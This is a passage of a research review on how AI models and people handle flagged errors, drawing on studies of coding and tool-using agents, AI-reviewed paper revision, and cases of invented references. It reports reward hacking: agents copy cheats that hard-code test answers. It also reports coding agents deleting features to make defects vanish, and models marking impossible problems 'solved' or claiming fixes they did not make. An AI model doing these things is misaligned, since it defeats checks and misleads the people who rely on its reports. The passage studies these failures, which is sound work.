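In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own, repeated the exchange up to five times, and asked the question again. Average accuracy fell by 36% on programming problems and 37% on problems about shapes. Nobody in these conversations objected to the wrong answer, so little prompted the models to change it. Cheng and colleagues told their models to verify the draft and showed them at most two drafts, which may be why the strongest of those models did so much better.

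*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in long tasks. The more errors the researchers planted in a model's history, the less accurate its later steps became. Among models that answer without reasoning first, larger ones were affected too.

Ignoring a bad draft is also a different skill from repairing one. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted errors. The models became much better at ignoring wrong answers in the context, but not reliably better at correcting their own answers over several turns. The training let them do about as well as if the wrong answer were not there, which doesn't help much with questions they couldn't answer in the first place.

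### Replacing the first error

An early error can also affect the rest of the same text, as when the 12% led to the "sharp decline" and the closure of two routes. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether correcting the first error prevents later ones. In the second of two studies, they collected 111 answers that three models gave to obscure factual questions. Each answer contained a wrong fact followed by at least one claim that built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

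The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1% when the correct fact replaced the first error. A different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the drop is not good evidence that the first error had caused many of the others. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both versions, 54.6% had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

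When Sadi and colleagues asked the 111 questions again separately, the models answered only two correctly, so a bad start had not kept them from giving answers they knew. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may interrupt a chain of claims, or that some of the later errors had nothing to do with the first.

The selection of answers probably explains part of the drop too. The experiment included only answers in which the model had built on its wrong fact, so almost any new continuation would tend to look better. Sampling several new continuations from the original wrong fact would show how much of the drop comes from simply writing the rest again.

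This weakly supports having the model rewrite everything in the bus report that follows from the wrong figure, not just the figure itself. It is also a reason to check the rewritten text, since nearly half of the answers still had a later error after the correct fact was inserted.

### Copying work that a reviewer rejected

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a more distant comparison, examines whether agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code to produce the answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

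When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96% of agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna copied it. When the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. It is hard to tell how many of the 59 were copying, because agents in other experiments cheated without seeing any cheat. The number that did so ranged from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, depending on whether the instructions said that code passing the tests would be accepted.

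These agents had an incentive that the analyst's model lacks. The cheat passed the test, so even a rejected cheat showed them how to get a passing result, whereas a wrong passenger figure is useless. The effect also varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 trials.

Agents copied an accepted cheat whether the record showed it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84 agents) or a teammate's (all 84). Handing the failed attempt to another agent may therefore not help if the attempt stays in view.

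Starting a new conversation did help. When agents stayed in the same conversation, they cheated on the next problem in 70% of cases if they had seen an accepted cheat on the previous one, and in 32% if they had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

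## Tests of coding and tool-using agents

Software is the clearest test of a fix because anyone can run the corrected program and see whether it still crashes, whereas a reader needs the spreadsheet to check a new figure in the bus report. But a program can stop crashing without the underlying fault being fixed.

### How an alarm can stop without a repair

Suppose the transport office uses a short Python program to write a line about each bus route:

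```python
def summary(last_year, this_year):
    text = f"{this_year} passengers"
    change = (this_year - last_year) / last_year
    text += f", {change:+.0%} on last year"
    return text
```

For a route that fell from 50,000 passengers to 49,000, the program writes "49000 passengers, -2% on last year". For a route that opened this year, last year's figure is zero, so the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. A test that runs it on a new route will flag the error. This version passes the test:

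```python
def summary(last_year, this_year):
    return f"{this_year} passengers"
```

The crash is gone, but so is the yearly change for every route in the city. A real repair skips the division only when there is nothing to compare with:

```python
def summary(last_year, this_year):
    text = f"{this_year} passengers"
    if last_year > 0:
        change = (this_year - last_year) / last_year
        text += f", {change:+.0%} on last year"
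    return text
```

Both versions pass the first test. A second test on an established route would distinguish them, but someone who has just reported a crash has little reason to write one.

### Removing the feature along with the defect

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often coding agents do this. The study planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most defects broke a project rule that the code does not reveal, such as a ban on console output in certain files or a requirement that every new command come with a test. Three Claude models worked on each change five times without help and five times with findings from a program called CodeAssure. Without help, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems it found. CodeAssure's findings gave the agent the location of each violation and a description of what the repair should achieve, but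 no code. The agent got a second attempt in these runs if any findings remained.

Wynter counted a defect as gone if it no longer appeared in the code. The repaired code also had to compile, keep the files that the change had added, and preserve the new feature.

| Model | CodeAssure findings | Defect gone | Feature removed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | No | 38% | 10% | 26% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 91% | 6% | 69% |
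| Sonnet 5.5 | No | 72% | 25% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 96% | 2% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | No | 80% | 35% | 45% |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 100% | 0% | 93% |

Fable without help repaired slightly less than Sonnet, but it looks better if the only measure is whether the defect was gone, because it removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs.

The deletions stopped because of a separate check in CodeAssure that reports when an agent has deleted a file the change added, not because of the findings about broken rules. With that check turned off, Sonnet removed the feature in 29 runs, about as often as it did without any findings (31). The check did not catch every removal. Across all the conditions, 21 apparent repairs in Python kept the file but removed the behaviour the change was meant to add.

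A precise flag can also make a repair too narrow. One defect broke four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired the whole defect every time without the findings.

Wynter discloses working for CodeAssure Labs, which makes CodeAssure. The team wrote the scoring rules before running the agents, and the scoring program does not use CodeAssure. The outcome of every run is public, but outsiders can see the code changes and transcripts only under a confidentiality agreement. The team had configured CodeAssure with each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the planted defects broke. The rise from 45% to 93% is therefore good evidence that telling an agent which rule is broken helps, but weaker evidence for CodeAssure itself.

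The results with findings are more relevant to flagged errors than the rise is, because the agents without findings had no flag. Even with an accurate location and a second attempt, Haiku failed to produce a sound repair in 31% of runs, Sonnet in 10% and Fable in 7%. All nine of Fable's failures were in one project, where its code did not compile. The agents had no compiler, and a compiler's error messages would probably have led Fable to fix some of these failures. None of the agents had written the defects, so the failures were not due to agents fixing their own mistakes.

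Without a CodeAssure report, Sonnet and Fable altered the code in every run even when the change had no defect, and Fable deleted the new feature in five of 25 runs. The instruction to fix any problems apparently had the same effect as wrongly flagging an error. When CodeAssure reported nothing, the agents left the code alone, but they had also been given a different instruction, to fix only the reported findings.

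### Resuming just after an error

Agents that use tools can make errors that a better second answer won't fix. If an agent has paid a bill twice, it has to get the money back. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied 129 such errors that open models made in simulated tasks, such as customer service for a phone company. They saved the conversation and the state of the simulated system immediately after each error, so that different models could resume from the same point.

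Each model continued under four conditions. It received no help, a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, a notice that also identified the action, or a plan. The plan described the error and included a way to undo it if the researchers knew one.

Before running these tests, Dokme and colleagues worked out which errors could be fixed. For 57 of them, they found a sequence of permitted actions that undid the damage and ran it to make sure. For another 15, they showed from the simulator's code that no such sequence exists. In one of these, a user asked the agent to add a company to a watchlist, and the agent ordered a share instead. The simulator lets an agent cancel an order but not erase it from the record. Whether the remaining 57 errors can be fixed is unknown. These labels make it possible to tell an agent that faced an impossible repair from one that missed an easy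 one.

The models corrected about 2% of all 129 errors without help, 2% with either kind of notice, and 11% with a plan. These averages may understate how much notices help, because they include many small models and many errors that may have no fix. The next table shows results for four models on the 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, with three runs per error.

| Model | No help | Notice | Notice with location | Plan |
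|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50% | 61% | 70% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% |

GPT-6.1-sol, the newest of the four, corrected half of these errors without being told about them, and each extra piece of information helped. The older models needed the plan. On a second set of tasks, neither kind of notice helped even GPT-6.1-sol, which corrected 14 of 57 runs without help, 11 with the location and 42 with the plan. Some of the failures may have occurred because the agent lacked the information it needed to find an existing fix.

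Twelve of the 57 errors with a known fix were not corrected by any model in any run. Nine of the 12 came from tasks that only the ten open models, and not GPT-6.1-sol, attempted. Every model, including GPT-6.1-sol with a plan, failed to correct the other three.

Some failures to follow a plan look like feedback resistance but seem to come from difficulty in carrying out the plan. When the researchers also gave ten open models the exact commands for the repair, the share of errors corrected rose by another 14 percentage points. Other models made things worse. For example, in about a quarter of its customer-service runs with a plan, gpt-oss-20b left the error in place and made another change to the same phone line or account, similar to the repeated tool calls in Gumaan's experiments.

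Checking only whether the agent finished its task would have missed many of these failures. In the tasks with personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error, sometimes a duplicate payment, in place. On the second set of tasks, 84 runs with a plan corrected the error at some point, but 13 of them later undid the correction. Even when the researchers corrected the error themselves before handing over to the agent, in 20 of 180 runs the agent undid the correction at least once. It is therefore safer to check a fix at the end of the job than straight after the agent makes it.

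In most runs, the model continued a conversation in which a different model had made the error. Dokme and colleagues did not compare how well models recover from their own errors and from other models' errors, so the study can't show whether models have more trouble recovering from their own.

### Repairs that damage the rest

Models did repair their own work in a case study from *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026). The task came from SysMoBench, a test of how accurately language models can describe real software. Four Claude models each read the source code of a lock, which stops two parts of a program from using the same thing at once. Each then wrote a specification of the lock, in the form of a small JavaScript program that predicts what the lock will do next. Dubray compared the predictions with 28 recorded steps of the real lock. Each model was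 then shown its own specification, every step it had got wrong and what the real lock had done, and rewrote the specification once.

| Model | Steps right at first | Steps right after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Fable 5 | 14 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

Sonnet's result was partly luck, since it reached 28 in two later runs. Haiku still scored 6 after three rounds of feedback, the same score that a specification in which nothing ever changes would get.

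The results for Opus and Fable are good evidence that a model can repair its own errors, with its failed attempt in view, when the feedback is exact. The feedback contained the right answer for every failed step, so a model could have copied the answers into its program, but Dubray read the repaired programs and found no sign of this. The programs also handled ten situations that the recorded steps did not cover, but this is a weak test because the right answer in all ten was that nothing changes.

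Another experiment in the study suggests that Haiku failed because of the required format rather than a poor understanding of locks. The specification had to follow a software pattern with several interacting parts, and three rounds of accurate feedback had not fixed Haiku's errors. When Dubray asked for a single plain function instead, Haiku got all 28 steps right in each of five attempts. If a model keeps failing to correct a report in the office template, it may be worth trying a simpler template before switching models.

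The repairs were riskier on a harder system, Etcd Raft, which keeps copies of data on several computers in agreement. Each model wrote five specifications, and Dubray checked them against 97 recorded steps and some general rules. None of the 20 specifications passed every check at first, but six did after one round of repair, four by Fable and two by Opus. All five of Haiku's specifications ended with the same four steps wrong.

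Three of Sonnet's five rewrites sharply reduced the number of correct steps, from 95 to 59, from 95 to 47, and from 93 to 47. They fixed the steps quoted in the feedback but broke others that had worked, so a check of only the quoted steps would have missed the damage. By the break-even rule, when 95 of 97 steps are already right, a rewrite helps only if the repair rate is more than 47 times the regression rate. With only five specifications per model, it is unclear how often Sonnet would do this.

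Restricting what the model may change can limit the damage. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* on planning problems that a language model had turned into equations and then into code. In one example, the problem required 5B to be at least 2A, but the equations and the code both required it to be at most 2A. The right fix reverses the inequality in both places and changes nothing else.

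Wu and colleagues' system, OPT-Kraken, compares the equations and code with the original problem, locates the errors and decides how much has to change. For a local error, it lists the places the model may edit and the content it must preserve. It then checks the result and keeps the old version if the new one fails. Wu and colleagues compared this with asking the model to check everything and return a complete new version. In the next table, each model repaired its own output.

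| Model | Wrong answers repaired by full rewriting | Right answers spoiled by full rewriting | Wrong answers repaired by OPT-Kraken | Right answers spoiled by OPT-Kraken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.3% | 0.3% | 36.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.9% | 6.6% | 29.9% | 0.0% |

OPT-Kraken was clearly better overall, but it also does far more diagnostic work, so the table does not isolate the effect of restricting edits. A separate test removed only this restriction, letting DeepSeek rewrite the faulty part freely. The share of wrong answers it repaired fell from 36.9% to 24.4%, and the share of right answers it spoiled rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. The restriction therefore did more to raise repairs than to prevent damage, which was already rare. Careful diagnosis mattered more, since without it DeepSeek repaired only 12.4% of the wrong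 answers and spoiled 3.3% of the right ones.

Local repair is not always enough. If the equations lack a whole group of variables or constraints, OPT-Kraken discards them and starts again from the original problem, without the old version in view. These fresh starts accounted for 73% and 79% of its successful repairs to output from two of the other systems.

DeepSeek repaired 36.9% of its own errors, but only 10% to 15% of the errors made by four models trained specially for this kind of problem. If a model's own errors were especially hard for it to fix, one would expect the opposite. However, the errors were different, and some of the trained models' errors may have been harder for anyone to fix. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, whichever model had written them. DeepSeek was not told what was wrong, so part of the failure was in diagnosing the errors.

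### Reporting success without a repair

People often rely on the agent's own report to learn whether a fix worked. In Dokme and colleagues' customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. An agent can also admit an error without fixing it. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of runs but corrected it in none.

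A model can acknowledge a problem in its explanation and still report success. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was sound and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

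Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the reply described the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and still gave the status as "solved". In one problem, a gauge showed the left end of a beam moving down, although the other data meant that the end must lift. Fable pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, solved the rest and reported success. Software that reads only the status will miss the contradiction, though an engineer who reads the whole reply will see it.

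Eight of the 12 failures involved this kind of beam, so the habit may be less general than it appears from the count. AI raters, not engineers, judged whether each reply described the flaw, although numerical checks supported their judgement about the corrected answers. The study concerns faulty questions rather than flagged errors, but an analyst could run into the same problem if two columns of the spreadsheet contradict each other. The model might choose one, mention this in passing, and report that it has corrected the figure.

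The choice of status labels made a large difference. Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 in a run with the old labels at about the same time. The older Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. The gain for Opus 5 is less certain because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the old labels. Three of the four models tested also solved fewer of the sound problems with the new labels, and Opus 4.8 fell from 24 to 19.

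### A system in which agents fixed their own errors

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *Scientist Crew*, report a much more favourable case. Their system, ScientistCrew, uses 30 specialised agents to write a scientific paper from a folder of results. Programs check each agent's work before the next agent uses it, and other agents judge what programs can't, such as whether a figure is clear. Work that fails a check goes back to the agent that produced it, with the reason it failed. Over five runs the checks stopped 85 errors, and Nguyen and Bagci report that the agent responsible fixed every one.

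The largest group of errors concerned layout, such as text too small to read in print or a figure placed pages away from its first mention. The second largest concerned forms with an empty field or an entry that the system did not recognise. Some errors were substantive, such as a graph whose axis started at 50 and so exaggerated a drop. But most were easy to state exactly, and the system could check the agent's fix immediately, both of which make errors easier to repair, whoever does it.

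The 85 also counts failed checks separately for each round of fixing, so an error whose first fix failed and second worked counts as two errors stopped. The figure therefore cannot show how often the first fix succeeded. In the main run, one flagged problem remained at the end, a paragraph with six numbers where the system's style rules allowed two. The checks also raised eight false alarms, and the researchers changed the checks in response.

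Two people then examined five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single agent. They found only one wrong number among 618, in a paper by the single agent. Exaggerated claims were more common, and ScientistCrew's papers had them too. One of its papers included the claim that noisy labels in the data reduce the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one, logistic regression. ScientistCrew's auditor had approved a similar sentence because it was linked to a narrower claim that the data did support, and the agents could not fix errors that the checks had missed.

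Nguyen and Bagci responded by having the system list what a study did not test. The auditor then caught four of the five exaggerated sentences, up from three, but the researchers had already seen those sentences when they wrote the new rule.

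## Studies of documents revised by models and by people

A reader can check a corrected figure against a spreadsheet, or a replaced reference list against a library catalogue, but many criticisms of a document can't be checked this way. If the colleague had written that the case for closing two bus routes was too weak, someone would have to judge whether the next draft made it strong enough, and sensible people might disagree. Researchers who study revision at scale often leave that judgement to another model, so their results depend on the judging model as well as the reviser.

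### Why a higher score is weak evidence of repair

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated academic publishing with models as both authors and reviewers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 machine-learning papers, and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them alongside 100 papers by people. V3 then revised every rejected paper, meaning those that averaged less than 6 out of 10, including 22 it had written itself. The average score of those 22 rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and all of them passed within two rounds of revision.

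Li and colleagues compared each paper's original review with the review of its revised version to see whether the first round had addressed the criticisms. They excluded 56 criticisms that no edit to the text could address, such as a request for a comparison with another method. They report that 81 of the remaining 174 (46.55%) had led to an improvement.

Nobody examined all 174 criticisms. GPT-5 first separated the criticisms that the second review repeated from those that it dropped. Two members of the team then read the relevant passages before and after revision for each of the 117 dropped criticisms, and agreed that 81 had improved. The study counts every repeated criticism as unaddressed, although the revision may have partly met some of them. The published counts are also inconsistent. The appendix lists 133 repeated criticisms, which would leave 194 criticisms after the exclusions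 and make the share improved 41.8%. If 133 is a misprint for 113, the published percentage is right.

For the other 36 criticisms missing from the second review, the two readers did not agree that the text had improved. A model may simply raise different points when it reviews a paper afresh. So a new review of the bus report that doesn't mention the passenger figures would be only weak evidence that the figures are now right.

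The rise in scores is doubtful for a related reason. The 22 papers went to revision because R1 had scored them low. Scores vary from one review to the next, so papers chosen for low scores will tend to score higher next time even if nobody changes them. Rescoring the unrevised papers would have measured this effect. Li and colleagues do report scores from three other models, which had no part in choosing the papers. The average rose by 0.10 with GPT-4o, 0.19 with Qwen3 and not at all with a small Gemini 2.5 model, compared with 0.30 with R1.

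Better wording can also raise a score. When a model polished 40% of the text of some human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the revised AI papers gained. However, in the 15 pairs where R1 most favoured the AI paper over a human one on the same topic, people preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%.

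A reviewer's score can even contradict the written review. In an example the paper prints in full, a simulated author answers the criticisms with promises of future work. One reviewer replies that the submission still doesn't address the gaps, "leading to a reduction in the overall rating", but raises the rating from 4 to 5.

### Which criticisms revision can meet

The fixer in *LLM-REVal* could change only the text, and it had no real experiments to draw on because the research model had predicted its results instead of running any. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 30 papers by human authors, 25 of which a leading machine-learning conference had rejected, together with the code behind them. In each of five rounds, their system could change the code and run new experiments as well as rewrite the paper. An AI reviewer then read the new version without seeing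 the earlier ones.

The system resolved 128 of 150 (85.3%) weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, thin evidence and unclear writing. It resolved only two of 18 objections that the idea itself was not new or important enough.

Part of this difference comes from the system's instructions, which were to keep the paper's central contribution and to record a criticism as unresolved if the only way to address it was to replace that contribution. A system free to change the idea might have met more of these objections, but the result would arguably have been a different paper.

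Vats and colleagues examined 17 objections to the idea that were still present in the final reviews, and the reviewer had not invented most of them. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and all 23 cited works existed and supported the objections. In two cases, however, the cited work was a preprint of the paper under review. No revision could have answered that objection, and a person would probably not have raised it.

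In a separate sample of 500 rejected papers, a model attributed 35% of the rejections to the idea, 48% to execution and 17% to both. A system that can repair only execution would therefore leave a serious objection unresolved in about half of the papers.

The 85.3% figure is less certain than it looks, because Vats and colleagues do not make clear who decided whether a weakness was resolved. If they counted a weakness as resolved when later reviews stopped mentioning it, the figure has the same problem as the dropped criticisms in *LLM-REVal*.

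The average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53, but the second number uses the best of the five revisions of each paper. Taking the best of several noisy scores would produce some gain even if the revisions did nothing. One paper began at 5, and its revisions scored 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5. It counts as a gain of one point, although the final revision scored the same as the original. For the ten papers whose scores appear in the appendix, the best revision averages 1.3 points above the original and the final one only 0.5.

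A second AI reviewer, built at Stanford, also scored the revised papers higher, by 0.65 points compared with the first reviewer's 1.16. Its result is better evidence because the revisions weren't based on its comments.

Vats and colleagues also ran the system without reviews, giving it only a standing instruction to find and fix its own weaknesses. It had the same tools but improved much less, which agrees with earlier evidence that models revise better when someone else identifies the problem. But the only judge was the reviewer whose comments had guided the system in the other condition, so some of the advantage of reviews may come from learning what that reviewer liked.

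For the bus report, the results suggest that a model could strengthen a weak case for closing the routes if it had the passenger data and could analyse them. If the complaint was that the council had asked about fares, not routes, the model would probably not fix the problem however many times it revised the report.

### A general review and a list of located problems

A general review leaves the fixer to work out which passages need to change. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared such reviews with more precise feedback on 390 AI-generated papers. They measured six faults common in such papers, including sentences that repeat an earlier section, tables and sections that no other section mentions, and citations that the text never relates to other work. They paired each paper with a human-written one, usually on a similar problem, and used the average level of each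 fault in the human papers as the standard.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not written the papers, revised each one for three rounds. In one condition, it worked from another model's review of the paper's general strengths and weaknesses. In a second, it received a list of the faults, with their locations and instructions for fixing each kind. The third condition, SciSlopHarness, used a similar list and added a check in which Claude Sonnet 5 compared each changed paragraph with the original paper, the code and the experiment records, and reversed any change that they did not support.

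The table gives the distance from the human average for three of the faults. Zero is the human average, and a negative number means the revision overshot it.

| Fault | Original | General review | Located problems | Located problems and a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | +0.399 | +0.213 | −0.400 | +0.100 |
| Parts no other section mentions | +0.201 | +0.141 | −0.660 | +0.078 |
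| Isolated citations | +0.289 | +0.290 | −0.411 | +0.085 |

The general review closed only about a quarter of the total gap between the papers and the human level on these faults. Revising from the list of located problems removed so many faults that the papers ended up further below the human level than they had started above it.

In one paper, the list of faults included a sentence that repeated the abstract. Claude removed the repetition but also lost four citations, much as coding agents sometimes remove a feature along with its defect. In another paper, the list included a table that no other section mentioned, and Claude filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures. With the check in place, it added a single reference where the table supported a claim. The revision made without the check would have scored better on a count of remaining faults.

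Besides the check, the two conditions differed in their instructions. With the plain list, Claude's instructions were to treat any further cases "the same way", while in the harness they were to leave a problem alone if the repair would add text that the paper didn't need. When Oh and colleagues ran the harness without its check in a separate test, the papers came slightly closer to the human average (0.11 away instead of 0.17). However, 23% of the rounds broke a safeguard against damage such as lost citations or missing numbers, compared with none when the check was used. The milder instructions therefore probably prevented most of the overshooting, and the check prevented the damage.

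The comparison is a little unfair to the general review, which came from Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly old and small model. A better reviewer might have identified more of the faults. The harness also had advantages on the three faults not in the table. It could edit figures, which the other methods could not, and it got half credit for stating that a paper had no concrete example to show. Oh and colleagues report that, over all six faults, the harness left a gap 63% smaller than the next best method did. On the three in the table, the gap is 53% smaller.

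If the colleague sends the analyst a list of every place that depends on the 12% figure, the model is less likely to miss one. But the model may deal with the list by cutting sentences that the report needs, so somebody should compare the new draft with both the old draft and the list.

### Proposed fixes for errors in published papers

Other errors in documents have a definite right answer, even if no program can test for it. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for such errors in published AI papers, including faulty formulas, wrong calculations and text that contradicts a table. After a second pass to remove false alarms, GPT-5 proposed a fix for each remaining error. As far as anyone knows, it had not made these errors itself.

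GPT-5 proposed fixes for 207 of 240 errors that people had confirmed as genuine, and human researchers judged 157 of those fixes correct and adequate. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes, although the abstract describes it as 75.8% of the identified mistakes. Of all 240 errors, 65% received a correct and adequate fix, 21% received a wrong or inadequate one, and 14% received the answer "No immediate fix".

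GPT-5 had instructions to propose a correction only where the change was clearly safe, such as a mislabelled figure or an obvious typing error. The 207 cases were therefore ones it had classified as safe, yet about a quarter of the fixes failed. GPT-5 had also located and explained these errors itself, so the failures can't have been due to the errors going unflagged.

Some of the successes were more than typing corrections. One proof treated the size of a sum as equal to the sum of the sizes:

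G(a + b) = G(a) + G(b)

In general the left side can be smaller, so the equals sign should have been ≤. The proof also left out an absolute value. GPT-5 found and corrected both mistakes, and the proof then worked. They were easy to fix because the correct rule is standard and the rest of the argument still held.

According to Bianchi and colleagues, the errors without an immediate fix typically involved contradictions that were hard to resolve or would have required substantial rewriting. Two of the errors they describe show why a fixer might have to give up, though they do not report how GPT-5 answered in either case. In one paper, a procedure is described as running for 500 steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. A fixer could not tell from those two passages which number is right, but could from the researchers' records. In another paper, a reviewer found a counterexample to a theorem,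 so no change to the proof could have made the theorem true as stated.

Yang and Wang changed the status labels for impossible engineering problems and found that an explicit way to decline is useful. Here, that option sent 33 difficult errors back to people, but it did not prevent the 50 bad fixes, which looked just like the good ones. Running the same checker again would be only a partial safeguard, since it found 60% of the 90 errors the researchers had planted to test it.

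The study judged each proposal as a correction to one mistake. It did not produce revised papers, so it can't show how often accepting a correct fix would also require changing a later result or a sentence in the abstract.

### People who edit an AI draft

The analyst could also correct the report by hand, but the draft might still affect the result because people who start from an existing text tend to stay close to it, which is known as anchoring. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, studied 30 beginners writing audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each person described one short video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. Two of the drafts came from a simple prompt and two from a system that used professional guidelines.

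Editing a better draft took about 14 minutes, compared with 31 for a poorer draft and 38 for writing from scratch. But Do and colleagues found that a draft's wording could keep people's edits close to it, and that people did not always correct subtle inaccuracies.

Deletion records suggest that editors mostly removed clutter. Of 664 deletions from the poorer drafts, 83% removed a description that repeated one nearby, while only 19 (3%) removed something false, all in the same video about origami. None of the 55 deletions from the better drafts removed a false description. These counts don't measure how many errors remained, because the better drafts may have contained few and editors may have corrected others by rewriting them. Repetition is also easier to notice than a plausible but wrong description.

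Nobody had told these editors where the errors were, so the study is evidence about anchoring and failing to notice errors, not about failing to repair flagged ones. A person who knows that the 12% is wrong will almost certainly change it. Anchoring is more likely to affect the surrounding text, such as the "sharp decline" in the introduction, which still reads well and which the colleague's message did not mention. Do and colleagues cite similar concerns from research on machine translation, where editors may lightly adjust a flawed sentence that needs rebuilding.

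To study the analyst's situation experimentally, researchers could tell three groups of editors about the same error. The first group would correct the flawed draft by hand, the second would correct it with help from the model that wrote it, and the third would rewrite the passage from the spreadsheet without seeing the draft. If the third group left fewer traces of the old figure, the draft itself would be part of the problem, and if the second group left more than the first, the model's help would be too.

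## Case reports from courts, consulting and journals

Invented references offer a way to study failed fixes outside experiments. A reader can usually show that a court case or journal article doesn't exist by looking it up, and letters and court filings often record what the writer did next. These errors should be easy to fix, since the writer can delete the reference or copy the details of a real source. So the difficulty of the task is a poor explanation when the fix contains new false references.

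### Withdrawing the wrong cases

A group of aviation workers sued two companies over their pandemic rules on vaccination, masks and testing. After a lower court dismissed the suit, their lawyer, Anthony Sabatini, appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. According to Judge Grant (2026), in *Akerlund v. Atlas Air*, his opening brief relied on at least eight cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the Eleventh Circuit itself.

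The companies pointed out the invented cases in Sabatini's opening brief. In a late proposed reply brief, he acknowledged that some citations were "erroneous or unverifiable" and asked to withdraw eight cases. All eight were invented too, but none matched the invented cases in the opening brief.

One case name, *Koutsouradis v. Delta Air Lines*, does appear in both briefs, but Grant explains in a footnote that the reply brief attributes it to a different court. Because the same parties can go through several courts, lawyers identify a decision by its court, date and place of publication as well as the parties' names. The two citations therefore refer to different decisions, neither of which exists, and withdrawing one leaves the other in place. The opinion lists nine invented cases from the opening brief, so eight would remain even if the two citations counted as the same case.

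Grant does not say how Sabatini compiled his list. Sabatini could have copied the names from his own opening brief in a few minutes. The seven new names, each with a plausible court and reference number, look more like the work of a language model listing the bad citations without seeing the brief.

The court upheld the dismissal and referred Sabatini to its committee on lawyers' conduct. The appeal would probably have failed even with real citations, because Grant also found the workers' claims "remarkably weak".

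### Three reference lists for one article

In March 2026, Retraction Watch, a news site about corrections and withdrawals of research, reported a similar problem in the medical journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. A hospital librarian in England could not find two references from an article about the psychological burden of an ileostomy, a type of bowel surgery. She looked up the rest and found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. She told the publisher, Springer Nature, which began to investigate.

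The author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft, and that a brain injury affects her attention to detail. She had used AI and other tools while drafting. Each round of refinement had produced invented references, and she had left some in to check later.

She then sent Retraction Watch a new draft with 21 references and copies of the articles she said the work was based on. The site could verify only four of the 21. The copies included real articles, but most did not match the list, which gave different titles, authors, journals or page numbers. When the site asked about this, she sent a third list of 25 references, all of which appeared to be real.

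The share of verifiable references rose only from 14% in the published article to 19% in the second list. The author apologised for the confusion but did not explain it, so it is unknown whether a language model helped produce the second list. She had real articles available, and if those were her sources, she only had to copy their details.

The third list is clearly better, but Retraction Watch checked only whether the references seemed to exist, not whether they supported the article. The author said, "The article content and all claims remain unchanged."

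### Deloitte's replacement references

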